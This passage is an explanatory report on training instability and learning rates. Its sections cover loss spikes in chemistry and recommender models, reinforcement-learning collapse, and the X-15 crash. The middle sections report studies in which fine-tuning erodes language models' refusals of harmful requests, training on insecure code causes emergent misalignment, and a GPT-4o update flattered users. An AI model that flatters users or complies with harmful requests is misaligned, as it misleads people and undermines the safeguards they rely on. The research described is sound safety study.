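Similar failures occur outside chatbots, but not always for the same reasons. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes MIST, a family of models with up to 1.8 billion weights that learn from molecules written as strings of text. When the team moved to larger datasets, the training loss sometimes jumped and did not come back down. If nobody noticed, the run continued without reaching a good solution.

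The team tried many remedies. A much lower learning rate prevented the jumps, but training was slower and the final loss was higher. More weight decay only delayed them. The jumps happened on different kinds of hardware and with the data in different orders, and the team could not trace them to particular examples. Models with fewer than 10 layers did not have the problem.

The final solution was to lower beta2 and normalize signals before they entered each layer's calculations. The lower beta2 worked as Bai and colleagues would predict. MIST used the LAMB optimizer rather than Adam, but both keep the same kind of average of squared gradients.

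Unlike Chen and colleagues, Wadell and colleagues found that switching to 32-bit arithmetic made no difference. The two results may be compatible, because the time-bomb spikes came from rounding in the output layer, whereas Wadell and colleagues suspected damage to the middle layers, where some weights changed abruptly right after a jump. An unrecoverable rise in the loss can apparently have more than one cause, so a fix that works for one model may do nothing for another.

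### YouTube's ranking models

*Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem in a YouTube model that ranks a few hundred candidate videos already picked out for a user. In what the paper calls a micro-divergence, the loss jumps and then recovers, and the resulting model can be as good as one that never had the problem. In a full divergence, the loss rises sharply and never returns to its earlier level.

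The team measured quality mainly by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. After a full divergence the AUC fell to 0.5, meaning the model ranked videos no better than chance. Tang and colleagues write that deploying such a model by mistake would have "catastrophic" effects on users' experience. Engineers had taken steps to check a model's quality before it went live.

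The researchers attribute the failures to steps that were too large for the curvature at that moment. Adam's fading average can't be the cause, because the model used AdaGrad. They think recommendation models fail this way more easily because their data keep changing. The model trains continually on a moving window of recent data, so it needs a high learning rate to keep up, and sudden changes in the data may make the loss steeper. It also makes several predictions at once from shared layers, and a bad error in one prediction can spread through those layers to the others.

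The engineers tried raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training and widening the window of past data so that the data would change more gradually. Both changes helped for a while, but the loss diverged again when the model became more complex. Tang and colleagues found that even adding a new input or prediction task could make training unstable, so a learning rate that worked for one version of the model could fail in the next.

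## Can fine-tuning at the wrong learning rate change a model's behaviour unnoticed?

Yes, it can. Experiments on small open models show that fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, while the training loss falls normally. A high learning rate often makes this worse. Researchers disagree about whether a lower rate prevents the damage or only delays it. The choice of training data can matter just as much as the learning rate.

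### How a model can forget while its loss improves

Catastrophic forgetting can go unnoticed because the loss only measures errors on the examples it is computed on. A model with two weights shows how this happens.

Suppose a model gives each request a score s and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The score is a for a harmless request and a + b for a harmful one, where a and b are weights. At the start a is −1 and b is 3, so harmful requests score 2 and the model refuses 88% of them. A developer then fine-tunes the model on harmless requests with helpful answers. Each step lowers a, because refusing those requests is an error. The data contain no harmful requests, so b never changes.

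After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.5, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.02, but the model refuses only about 28% of harmful requests. At a learning rate of 0.05, the loss falls only to 0.14, and the model still refuses 75%. Anyone comparing the two loss curves would choose the model trained at 0.5. Checking the loss on new harmless requests would lead to the same choice, and only a behavioural test with harmful requests would reveal the problem.

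If the slower run continues for 1,000 steps, it reaches nearly the same loss as the faster one and refuses less than 30% of harmful requests. So in this example, a lower learning rate preserves the model's refusals only because the model has learned less.

Real training is noisier, which gives a lower rate another possible advantage. Each batch also pushes the weights in directions that don't matter for the new task, and these pushes vary at random. With plain gradient descent, N random pushes typically move a weight by

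learning rate × size of the noise × √N

At a tenth of the learning rate, the model needs about ten times as many steps to learn the same amount, so this random drift shrinks by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise itself. A lower rate or a larger batch could therefore protect untested behaviour, even if neither changes how well the model learns the new task.

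### Learning-rate tests

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and answers, and both models became more likely to comply with harmful requests. In their tests on Llama 2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made this effect stronger. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) warned in a 2024 policy brief on this work that letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings its risks closer to those of an open one, even if the customers have no direct access to the weights.

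Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor optimizer settings often cause the damage and that fine-tuning need not do much harm. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 harmless instructions with answers. After one standard run, the model gave unsafe answers to 15.96% of harmful prompts. The team adjusted the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and the number of batches that contribute to each step. With the best settings, the share fell to 4.62%, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following, stayed about the same.

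The team trained the slower runs for more passes to check that they weren't just learning less. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the share of unsafe answers stayed high however long training lasted. Lowering the rate to 0.00002 cut that share from 15.56% to 8.56%, with a similar or better MT-Bench score. This is evidence that a lower rate does more than postpone the damage, but it isn't conclusive. MT-Bench measures general usefulness, so two models with the same score may not have learned the same amount from Dolly. The main safety measure was also crude, since it counted an answer as safe if it contained any of a list of stock refusal phrases.

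Kim and colleagues also tested a memory parameter, c, which works like beta. It controlled a running average of the weights during training, which started from the original model and faded in the same way as Adam's averages of gradients. They used the averaged weights as the final model. After N steps, the original weights still make up a share cᴺ of the average. One pass through Dolly in batches of 32 takes 450 steps, which would leave about 1% of the original if c is 0.99 and about 64% if c is 0.999. Setting c too low gives little protection, while setting it too high means the model barely learns the new task. They report that the averaged model gave unsafe answers to about 2.7% of harmful prompts, although the training data contained no safety examples.

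Two other teams varied the learning rate while studying deliberate attacks. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, selected harmless examples that would damage a model's safety when used for fine-tuning. At learning rates above 0.00005, the harmfulness of the model's answers rose to a plateau, and the team suggests a lower rate as a simple safeguard. Because the examples were selected to do damage, the result is weaker evidence about accidents. When the team fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 100 examples picked at random from one dataset, its average harmfulness barely changed, going from 1.18 to 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5.

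Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured how far they could move a model's weights before its refusals failed. They compared the direction in which the developer's safety training had moved the weights with the direction in which harmful training moves them. Llama 2 tolerated a movement about 13 times as large in the safety direction as in the harmful one, and Google's Gemma 2 tolerated one about 67 times as large. They call the safe region a "narrow safety basin".

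The AsFT training method penalizes changes outside the first direction. It kept the share of unsafe answers low over a wider range of learning rates than two older defences that rely on added training examples. Those defences quickly became less effective outside a narrow range of rates. A developer who adopts such a defence and then changes the learning rate may therefore lose its protection without realising.

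By default, 10% of the training examples in these tests were harmful, so these tests too are closer to sabotage than to an accident. After ordinary fine-tuning on that mixture at a learning rate of 0.00005, a Llama 2 model gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 2.4% when all the training examples were harmless.

### Why the same settings can be safe on other data

Some harmless datasets weaken a model's safety far more than others. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca, another collection of harmless instructions, the model gave unsafe answers to 18.46% of harmful prompts. When they fine-tuned it on a third collection, ORCA, the rate was zero with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. The ORCA models also scored higher on MT-Bench than the Dolly model, so learning less does not explain why they kept refusing harmful prompts.

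ORCA's similarity to the data that developers use to teach refusals may be part of the reason. ORCA was the most similar of the three datasets, but Kim and colleagues considered its similarity score of 0.013 too low to be the full explanation. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how much safety a developer can preserve while improving a model at a task. Those limits depend on the similarity of the data, the overlap between the contexts in which the model uses them, and the shape of the loss that measures safety.

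Developers can't rely on the subject of the data to judge whether it is safe to train on. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites an experiment in which training on primary-school mathematics problems weakened Llama 2's safeguards.

### Does curvature make the damage inevitable?

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that poor settings don't fully explain the problem. Refusals appear to depend on a few directions in the space of a model's billions of weights. Fine-tuning on a harmless task should rarely push the weights in those directions, yet it often damages refusals.

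The paper's explanation is that training can start out in a safe direction and then bend towards a sensitive one. Suppose a task initially moves only a weight x, which has no effect on refusals, while refusals depend on a weight y. If the loss contains a term that multiplies x by y, the gradient for y is zero at first but grows as x moves. The drift in y then grows with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of the drift, and so with the fourth power of training time:

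damage ≥ constant × λγ²t⁴

Here t is training time, λ is the curvature in the sensitive directions, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly the task bends the training path towards them. Training for twice as long therefore does 16 times as much damage, which could explain why refusals sometimes seem to collapse suddenly.

In this theory, training time is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Halving the rate without adding steps would therefore reduce the early damage to a sixteenth. But if the developer also doubles the number of steps so that the model learns the task equally well, the benefit disappears. Kim and colleagues still found a benefit with longer training. Random noise between batches may explain the difference, because the theory assumes the weights follow a smooth path.

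Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable, but their proof applies only if refusals depend on a few highly curved directions, training on the task initially avoids them, and curvature then bends the training path towards them. Their fourth-power law also covers only the early part of training. Their experiments supported the first condition and tested whether overlap with the sensitive directions predicts harm, but did not test the law itself.

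Some of the paper's results contradict its claim that every fine-tuning run made the models more harmful. A small Llama 3.2 model's average harmfulness score fell from 1.11 to 1.10 after training on conversation summaries or on 100 mathematics problems with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

### A collapse after 25 steps

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found much faster damage in Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). They fine-tuned the models on harmless Alpaca examples and compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA. The table gives the share of harmful prompts the models answered unsafely and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%.

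| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1, unsafe answers | Llama 3.1, MMLU | Qwen2.5, unsafe answers | Qwen2.5, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

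The collapse took only 25 training steps (five passes through 100 examples in batches of 20). Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent it. One version of Llama 3.1 gave no unsafe answers at first, but after the same 25 steps it gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of harmful prompts.

After all its weights were trained on 5,000 examples, Llama 3.1 did little better than guessing on MMLU, so a developer would probably notice that something had gone wrong. The LoRA version trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying because it lost only about 3 points on MMLU and did slightly better than the original on BoolQ, a reading test, yet gave unsafe answers to almost half of the harmful prompts. Ordinary tests of ability could easily have missed the unsafe behaviour, much as a reader could have missed that DISCERN had put the wrong person in a story because its sentences were fluent.

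Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to a change in how the model goes from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. In a fine-tuned Llama 3.1, the internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher. Copying the original model's final-layer activity into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

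This explains why refusals were easy to recover. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to eliminate unsafe answers, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting each answer with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also suggests that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour within the weights without erasing it. Similarly, the two-weight model at the start of this section still has the weight b that distinguishes harmful requests, but a has fallen so far that b no longer produces a refusal. "Forgetting" may therefore be a misleading word for this kind of failure.

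The learning rate's contribution is less clear. For ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, Guo and colleagues used a rate of 0.00005, the highest that Kim and colleagues tried on Llama 2. MMLU scores fell almost to the level of guessing, which suggests that this rate was much too high for Llama 3.1, at least over five passes through 5,000 examples. A lower rate might have preserved the model's knowledge and more of its refusals. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several rates and train until all the models had learned the new task equally well.

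What counts as a low learning rate also depends on the training method. The LoRA runs used 0.0002, four times the rate of the ordinary runs, but did much less damage because LoRA restricts which changes are possible. ASAM, an optimizer designed to find flatter regions of the loss, also reduced the damage from 100 examples, though by less than LoRA. Both methods protected the models less well as the data grew. Guo and colleagues conclude that small changes can add up over a long run until refusals fail. If so, a developer who lowers the learning rate still needs to test the model again after training it for longer.

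### Constraints that adapt during training

Several papers propose limiting which values the weights can reach, as well as how fast they change. The simplest approach adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour to the loss, multiplied by a fixed coefficient. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues that a fixed coefficient fails because the gradient for the new task often opposes the gradient for safety, and the conflict changes during training. It recommends re-estimating the safety direction at every step and finds that a single safety example is enough to do so.

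This partly answers Springer and colleagues' objection that a constraint based only on the model's starting point soon becomes outdated. But conflicting gradients don't explain all of the damage. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, it still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples.

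*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) raises a different objection to penalties: they usually control only the average safety loss. Suppose a model has a safety loss of 0.10 on each of 100 harmful prompts. After fine-tuning, the loss is 0.02 on 95 of them and 1.5 on the other five. The average has improved to 0.094, but the model now fails on five prompts. The paper instead limits how often safety gets worse, and reports fewer such cases and better results on the new task than with standard methods.

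A developer can combine either method with a low learning rate. But both methods require safety examples, which someone fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose may not think to include.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also affect much more than refusals. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Models trained on similar code did not do this when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching, so the difference came from the data.

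Springer and colleagues also found that harmfulness depended on both the dataset and the training method. After ordinary fine-tuning, their Llama 3.2 model scored 3.82 for harmfulness when trained on risky financial advice, 3.65 on bad medical advice, and between 1.38 and 1.77 on three harmless datasets. With LoRA, the score rose to 4.71 for financial advice but dropped to 2.46 for medical advice.

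Neither comparison isolates the effect of the learning rate. Springer and colleagues cite other studies in which models stayed stable for several steps and then changed quickly. A higher rate would presumably make the quick change start sooner, but these results don't show whether a lower one would prevent it or only delay it. They are much stronger evidence that bad data can cause emergent misalignment than that a bad learning rate can.

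### The GPT-4o update

The best-known unintended change in a released model's behaviour had a cause other than the learning rate. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI mainly blamed the episode on changes to the rewards used in training. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. A lower learning rate would probably have changed the model less, but training would still have pushed it towards answers that pleased users.

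The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its release checks and released the model anyway. A change caused by a bad learning rate could be missed in the same way if nobody tested for it.

As of October 2026, no public post-mortem appears to have named a learning rate or any other optimizer setting as the cause of a released model's bad behaviour. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies rarely publish their fine-tuning settings. Outsiders who see only a model's answers also can't tell whether the learning rate or the data caused it to lose its refusals.

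## Why are systems that learn from their own actions easier to upset?

When a system learns from its own actions, a bad training step changes how it acts, which changes what it learns from next. It may stop taking the actions that would reveal its mistake. A model trained on a fixed set of examples will see the right answers again after a bad step, and training on them can correct the error.

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and makes the rewarded actions more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) point out in *No Representation, No Trust* that the situations an agent meets in training and the rewards it gets depend on its changing policy.

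### One lucky reward

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. Action A earns a reward of 1 in 40% of attempts and action B in 60%, so B is better. The agent has one adjustable score, s, and chooses A with probability

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

At the start s is 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. A standard learning rule called REINFORCE changes s after every attempt:

if the agent chose A: new s = old s + learning rate × reward × (1 − p)

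if the agent chose B: new s = old s − learning rate × reward × p

On its first attempt the agent happens to choose A and gets a reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, s rises to 0.05 and the probability of choosing A rises to about 51%. The agent still tries both actions, and since B pays more often, each attempt now lowers s by about 0.005 on average. At that rate, it takes about ten attempts to cancel the effect of the lucky reward.

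With a learning rate of 10, s jumps to 5 and the probability of choosing A rises to 99.3%. The agent now tries B only about once in 150 attempts, and even less often after each further reward for A. The chance that B has not earned a single reward is still about 60% after 1,000 attempts and about 43% after 10,000.

The agent could still recover. If it tried B right after the jump and got a reward, s would fall by 9.9, and the agent would switch from choosing A 99% of the time to choosing B 99% of the time. It would then be right, but only by luck, and another surprise could reverse its behaviour again.

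The delivery model in the first section doesn't have this problem, because it learns from a record of past deliveries that stays the same however badly it predicts.

### Limits on how far a policy can move

Engineers usually limit how much one batch of experience can change the policy. The most widely used method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares the new probability of an action with its probability when the agent chose it:

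r = new probability / old probability

PPO often takes several steps on the same batch. If an action turned out better than expected, a rule called clipping stops PPO from reinforcing it further once r passes a limit, typically 1.2. In the example, the limit corresponds to a 60% probability of A. At a learning rate of 0.1, nine steps on the lucky reward would raise the probability of A to about 61%, and clipping would then stop the increase.

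At a learning rate of 10, clipping would not help. Before the first step, the ratio of new to old probability is 1, so PPO clips nothing, and that step takes the probability to 99.3%. Clipping removes the gradient that would push the policy further, but it doesn't shorten the step that crosses the limit or pull the policy back afterwards.

Another common safeguard is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward in proportion to the distance between the policy and a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The distance is

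KL = sum over all actions of p × log(p / reference p)

The KL divergence from the original 50–50 policy is about 0.0003 after the small step and 0.65 after the large one, so the penalty is about 2,000 times as large after the large step. But the penalty also acts only after the policy has moved. Once the probability has reached 99.3%, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 would lower s from 5 by only about 0.03 at the next step, with the same learning rate of 10.

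Both safeguards compare probabilities only in situations the agent has recently encountered. A network uses the same weights for all situations, so a step that looks small in the recent ones can change its behaviour in others. Moalla and colleagues found that PPO's limit becomes less effective as the network loses its ability to distinguish between situations internally, and that each problem makes the other worse.

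### Policy collapse

PPO can fail even after it has learned a task well. Dohare, Lan and Mahmood showed in a 2023 workshop paper, *Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that an agent's performance can collapse if training continues for long enough.

*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reproduced the effect with default settings on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to control simulated bodies. In several tasks, performance under PPO and Adam rose and then gradually fell. The KL distance between successive policies grew during training, so each update tended to change the agent's behaviour more. When the researchers kept every weight within a fixed range, the changes stayed small and the agents kept improving. The paper shows only the tasks in which performance collapsed and mentions others in which it didn't, so we can't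 tell from it how common collapse is.

Dohare and colleagues' explanation is that when Adam's memory settings, the betas, are left at their defaults, a sudden rise in the gradients can produce the oversized steps described in the section on Adam. Such a rise is more likely in reinforcement learning because a change in the policy also changes the data. An oversized step can then change the policy again, and the cycle can repeat.

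Their remedy was to make beta1 and beta2 equal. Adam's m and v are then averages of the gradient and its square, with the same weighting of past steps. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so m/√v stays between −1 and 1 and no weight moves by more than the learning rate in one step.

In *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), a PPO agent learning to drive a simulated car reached an average score of 800 within 400,000 time steps, held steady until about 600,000 and then suddenly became unstable. Setting both of the optimizer's betas to 0.99 didn't solve the problem. With that setting, the agent reached 700 in fewer than 100,000 steps, sooner than the project's other agents, but then quickly collapsed.

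Equal betas limit the size of each step but not its direction. Raising beta1 from 0.9 to 0.99 also makes Adam average gradients over about 100 steps instead of 10, so gradients from an outdated policy affect the weights for longer. That could explain the second collapse, but the project did not test it, and results from one simulated car are weak evidence either way. To find out how much the learning rate mattered, someone would have to repeat both runs at several rates.

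### Loss of plasticity

An agent whose policy has collapsed might still recover by learning, but some networks can't because long training has reduced their ability to learn anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, which leaves the ability to learn intact.

The clearest demonstration used an image classifier rather than an agent. For *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare and colleagues turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a sequence of thousands of tasks. In each task, the network had to learn to tell two kinds of image apart. Although the tasks did not get harder, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers would achieve.

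The same group extended this work in *Nature* in 2024. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep walking while the floor's friction changed from time to time. PPO learned well at first and later did much worse.

Agents that play video games show the same decline. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abbas, Zhao and colleagues found that agents lost their ability to learn good policies as they cycled through a series of Atari games. Even in a single game, an agent's data changes because it reaches new situations as it improves.

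One cause is that parts of the network stop working. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of inactive neurons grew during training in various agents and games. Periodically resetting those neurons kept the networks able to learn.

A high learning rate can switch off a neuron in one step. Suppose a neuron outputs wx + b when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, w is 2 and b is −0.5. On an example where x is 1, the gradient is 3 for both w and b. A learning rate of 0.1 changes them to 1.7 and −0.8, and the neuron still responds to large inputs. A learning rate of 1 changes them to −1 and −3.5. The output and the gradient are then zero for every possible input, so no later step will reactivate the neuron unless its inputs change.

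Many small steps can have the same result, so a low learning rate isn't guaranteed to prevent it. Dohare and colleagues saw plasticity decline with many network designs and optimizers, and linked the decline to weights growing very large as well as inactive neurons. A high learning rate probably speeds up both, but the underlying problem is that a network starts each new task with weights left over from the last one instead of fresh random weights.

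### Replay buffers

Many agents reduce their dependence on recent behaviour by learning from a store of past experience, called a replay buffer. When the buffer is full, each new record usually replaces the oldest one.

Suppose an agent adds one record per step to a buffer and, every four steps, trains on 32 records chosen at random from it. If the buffer holds N records, each record stays for N steps, so N/4 batches could include it, each with a probability of about 32/N. A record is therefore used 8 times on average, whatever the size of the buffer. But a larger buffer makes the records older when they are used. Their average age is N/2 steps, which is 500 for a buffer of 1,000 and 500,000 for a buffer of 1 million.

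If an agent's buffer is too small, the agent can forget a danger because it has learned to avoid it. Suppose a robot's buffer holds its last 10,000 steps, and the robot learns not to walk off a ledge. After 10,000 steps without a fall, the buffer contains no falls. Later training can then change the weights that kept the robot away from the ledge, and nothing corrects them until the robot falls again. A lower learning rate would only delay the forgetting.

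If the buffer is too large, the agent adapts slowly. For example, if a door in the robot's building closes for good, then 1,000 steps later 99.9% of the records in a buffer of 1 million will still date from when the door was open.

In 2015, the researchers who built DQN, a well-known agent for Atari games, used a buffer of 1 million records, and many later projects copied the number. In *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, Zhang and Sutton (2017) objected that hardly anyone tuned it. They tested buffer sizes in simpler systems, where other components could not hide the effect, and found that both small and large buffers could seriously harm learning. For large buffers, they proposed including the newest record in every batch. Without this change, the newest record in a buffer of 1 million has about a 0.003% chance of being in the next random batch of 32.

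In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), Fedus and colleagues varied the size of the buffer separately from the replay ratio, the number of training updates per step of experience. Larger buffers substantially improved some agents but didn't help others. This depended mainly on whether the agent used n-step returns, which estimate the value of an action from the next several rewards instead of just one. So the right buffer size depends on the rest of the algorithm as well as on the task.

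It also depends on which records the buffer keeps. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) trained agents on a sequence of tasks lasting 900 million frames, with buffers of 450 million, 50 million and 5 million records. Each buffer kept a random sample of the agent's whole past. A buffer that kept only the latest 5 million frames would have contained nothing from the early tasks. All three sizes worked well, and agents with the smallest buffer were only slightly more prone to catastrophic forgetting. The paper suggests that they may have overfitted the few old records they had.

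*Endpoint Replay* (2026) still describes large buffers as almost always better in conventional reinforcement learning, but the method it presents performed comparably in one environment with a buffer 50 times smaller. Agents have also begun to reuse their records far more. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that four or more updates per step are now common in the best agents. With batches of 32, four updates per step would use each record 128 times instead of 8. Several studies found that this reuse speeds up learning without harming performance, but it also gives any fault in the records many more chances to affect the weights.

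### Entropy collapse in language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at reasoning. The model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, for instance, and a program rewards the correct ones. The most common way for the policy to narrow is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

entropy = −(sum over all tokens of p × log p)

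The two-action agent's entropy falls from 0.69 at the start to 0.04 after the jump to 99.3%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same change in language models, which end up giving almost all their probability to a small set of tokens. The models also become poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence is a worse guide to whether they are right.

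A narrow policy has less to learn from. If a model solves a hard problem in 10% of independent attempts, 32 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 97% of the time, and training can reinforce that answer. If all 32 answers are nearly the same, they will probably all be wrong, and the model will get no reward that could lead it to a better method.

Entropy can collapse even at a reasonable learning rate. *Revisiting Entropy* attributes this mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, meaning those from answers that did better than average. A model samples its likely tokens most often, so when an answer succeeds, training mostly strengthens choices the model already preferred. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead attributes the collapse to poorly ordered training problems and to methods that treat every token as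 equally important.

The LessWrong post *mode collapse in rl may be fueled by the update equation* suggests that the learning rule itself may make a system abandon good answers. Suppose one answer always earns a reward of 1 and another always earns 0.9. The second reward is always below the average of the two, so a rule that compares each reward with the average will keep lowering the second answer's probability until it is almost zero, and the learning rate determines only how quickly this happens.

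The usual safeguards are only partly effective. A fixed-coefficient reward for high entropy does not reliably prevent collapse, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that sampling more randomly delays collapse but doesn't stop it. KL penalties and changes to PPO's clipping limits can help. A lower learning rate can also help, as it did in an experiment on a different kind of collapse.

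### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Large reinforcement-learning runs use a fast inference engine to write the answers and a separate training engine to compute the gradients. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, both load the same weights but do the arithmetic in different orders and with different rounding, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The model therefore learns from text that a slightly different model wrote. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks are used.

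The errors add up over a long answer. If the two engines' probabilities differ by 1% per token in random directions, their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer typically differ by a factor of about 1.4. If all the differences go in the same direction, the factor is about 21,000.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an example of this in *Beyond Precision*. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on about 13,000 mathematics problems. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the 4-billion-weight model's accuracy collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch between the engines grew. The gradients had been getting larger, although they should shrink as a model fits its training data, and the team concluded that they were increasingly made up of noise.

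Zhang and colleagues then lowered the learning rate to 0.0000001 and changed nothing else, and the mismatch stayed under control. If rounding alone caused the mismatch, the size of the training steps should have made no difference. They suspect that training drives the weights into sharply curved regions where small rounding errors have larger effects, but they leave this open. They also argue that the slower run wasn't just the same run stretched across ten times as many steps, because its curve had a different shape.

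The standard correction multiplies each gradient by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities and limits extreme ratios. Only one of the versions the team tried prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed it, but the model then failed more completely than with no correction. Higher numerical precision, which prevented the time-bomb spikes described earlier, did not prevent this collapse.

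Answer length was an early sign of trouble. Around step 100, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Zhang and colleagues proved that the worst possible error in the gradient grows with the square of the length, so answers three to four times as long raise it by a factor of 9 to 16. When the team began cutting the learning rate at step 204 for the smaller model and step 160 for the larger one, both runs stayed stable, reached a higher peak accuracy and kept more entropy in their policies.

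*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) explains the feedback differently. It finds that the numerical difference between the engines stays roughly constant during training, while the policy lag grows. This lag arises because the training engine keeps updating its weights while the sampler still uses older ones. The lag biases the next updates, which can increase the lag further.

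Weighting the answers by their probability ratios breaks this loop only while the weights are fairly even. The paper sets the limit at an effective sample size of half the number of answers. For example, four answers with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 7 are worth only about 1.9 equally weighted answers, just below the limit of 2. Below the limit, the paper's method gives the sampler the model's latest parameters.

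The two papers disagree about whether the numerical mismatch between the engines grows. They studied models of different sizes (0.6 and 1.7 billion weights in the October paper), so neither result rules out the other. The mismatch exists at any learning rate, but a high rate would be dangerous under both explanations, because larger updates also make an outdated sampler differ more from the model in training.

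### The X-15 crash

The closest physical accident is the crash of the third X-15, an experimental rocket plane that broke up during its descent on 15 November 1967, killing Major Michael Adams. Its flight controller, the MH-96, adjusted its own settings in flight but did not use a neural network. NASA's safety review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), calls it the first and only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

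The controller compared how fast the aircraft was rotating with how fast the pilot wanted it to rotate, and moved the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. The factor of proportion, called the gain, worked much like a learning rate. In a simplified version that ignores delays, each correction multiplies the error by

1 − gain × effectiveness of the control surfaces

The calculation is the same as for the bowl, with effectiveness in place of curvature. In thin air the surfaces have little effect. If their effectiveness is 0.1 and the gain is 15, each correction multiplies the error by −0.5, which is safe. If the effectiveness rises to 1 in thicker air and the gain stays at 15, each correction makes the error 14 times as large.

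The MH-96 controller was supposed to change the gain in time. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the aircraft's controls began to oscillate slightly, then kept that oscillation below a set size. Its only evidence that the gain was too high was this oscillation, which its own actions produced.

NASA's engineers had seen this fail. A large or rapid command from the pilot could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so the controller raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The control surfaces then swung back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, and the swinging sustained itself. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, saturation in one could leave the pilot with no control over the other.

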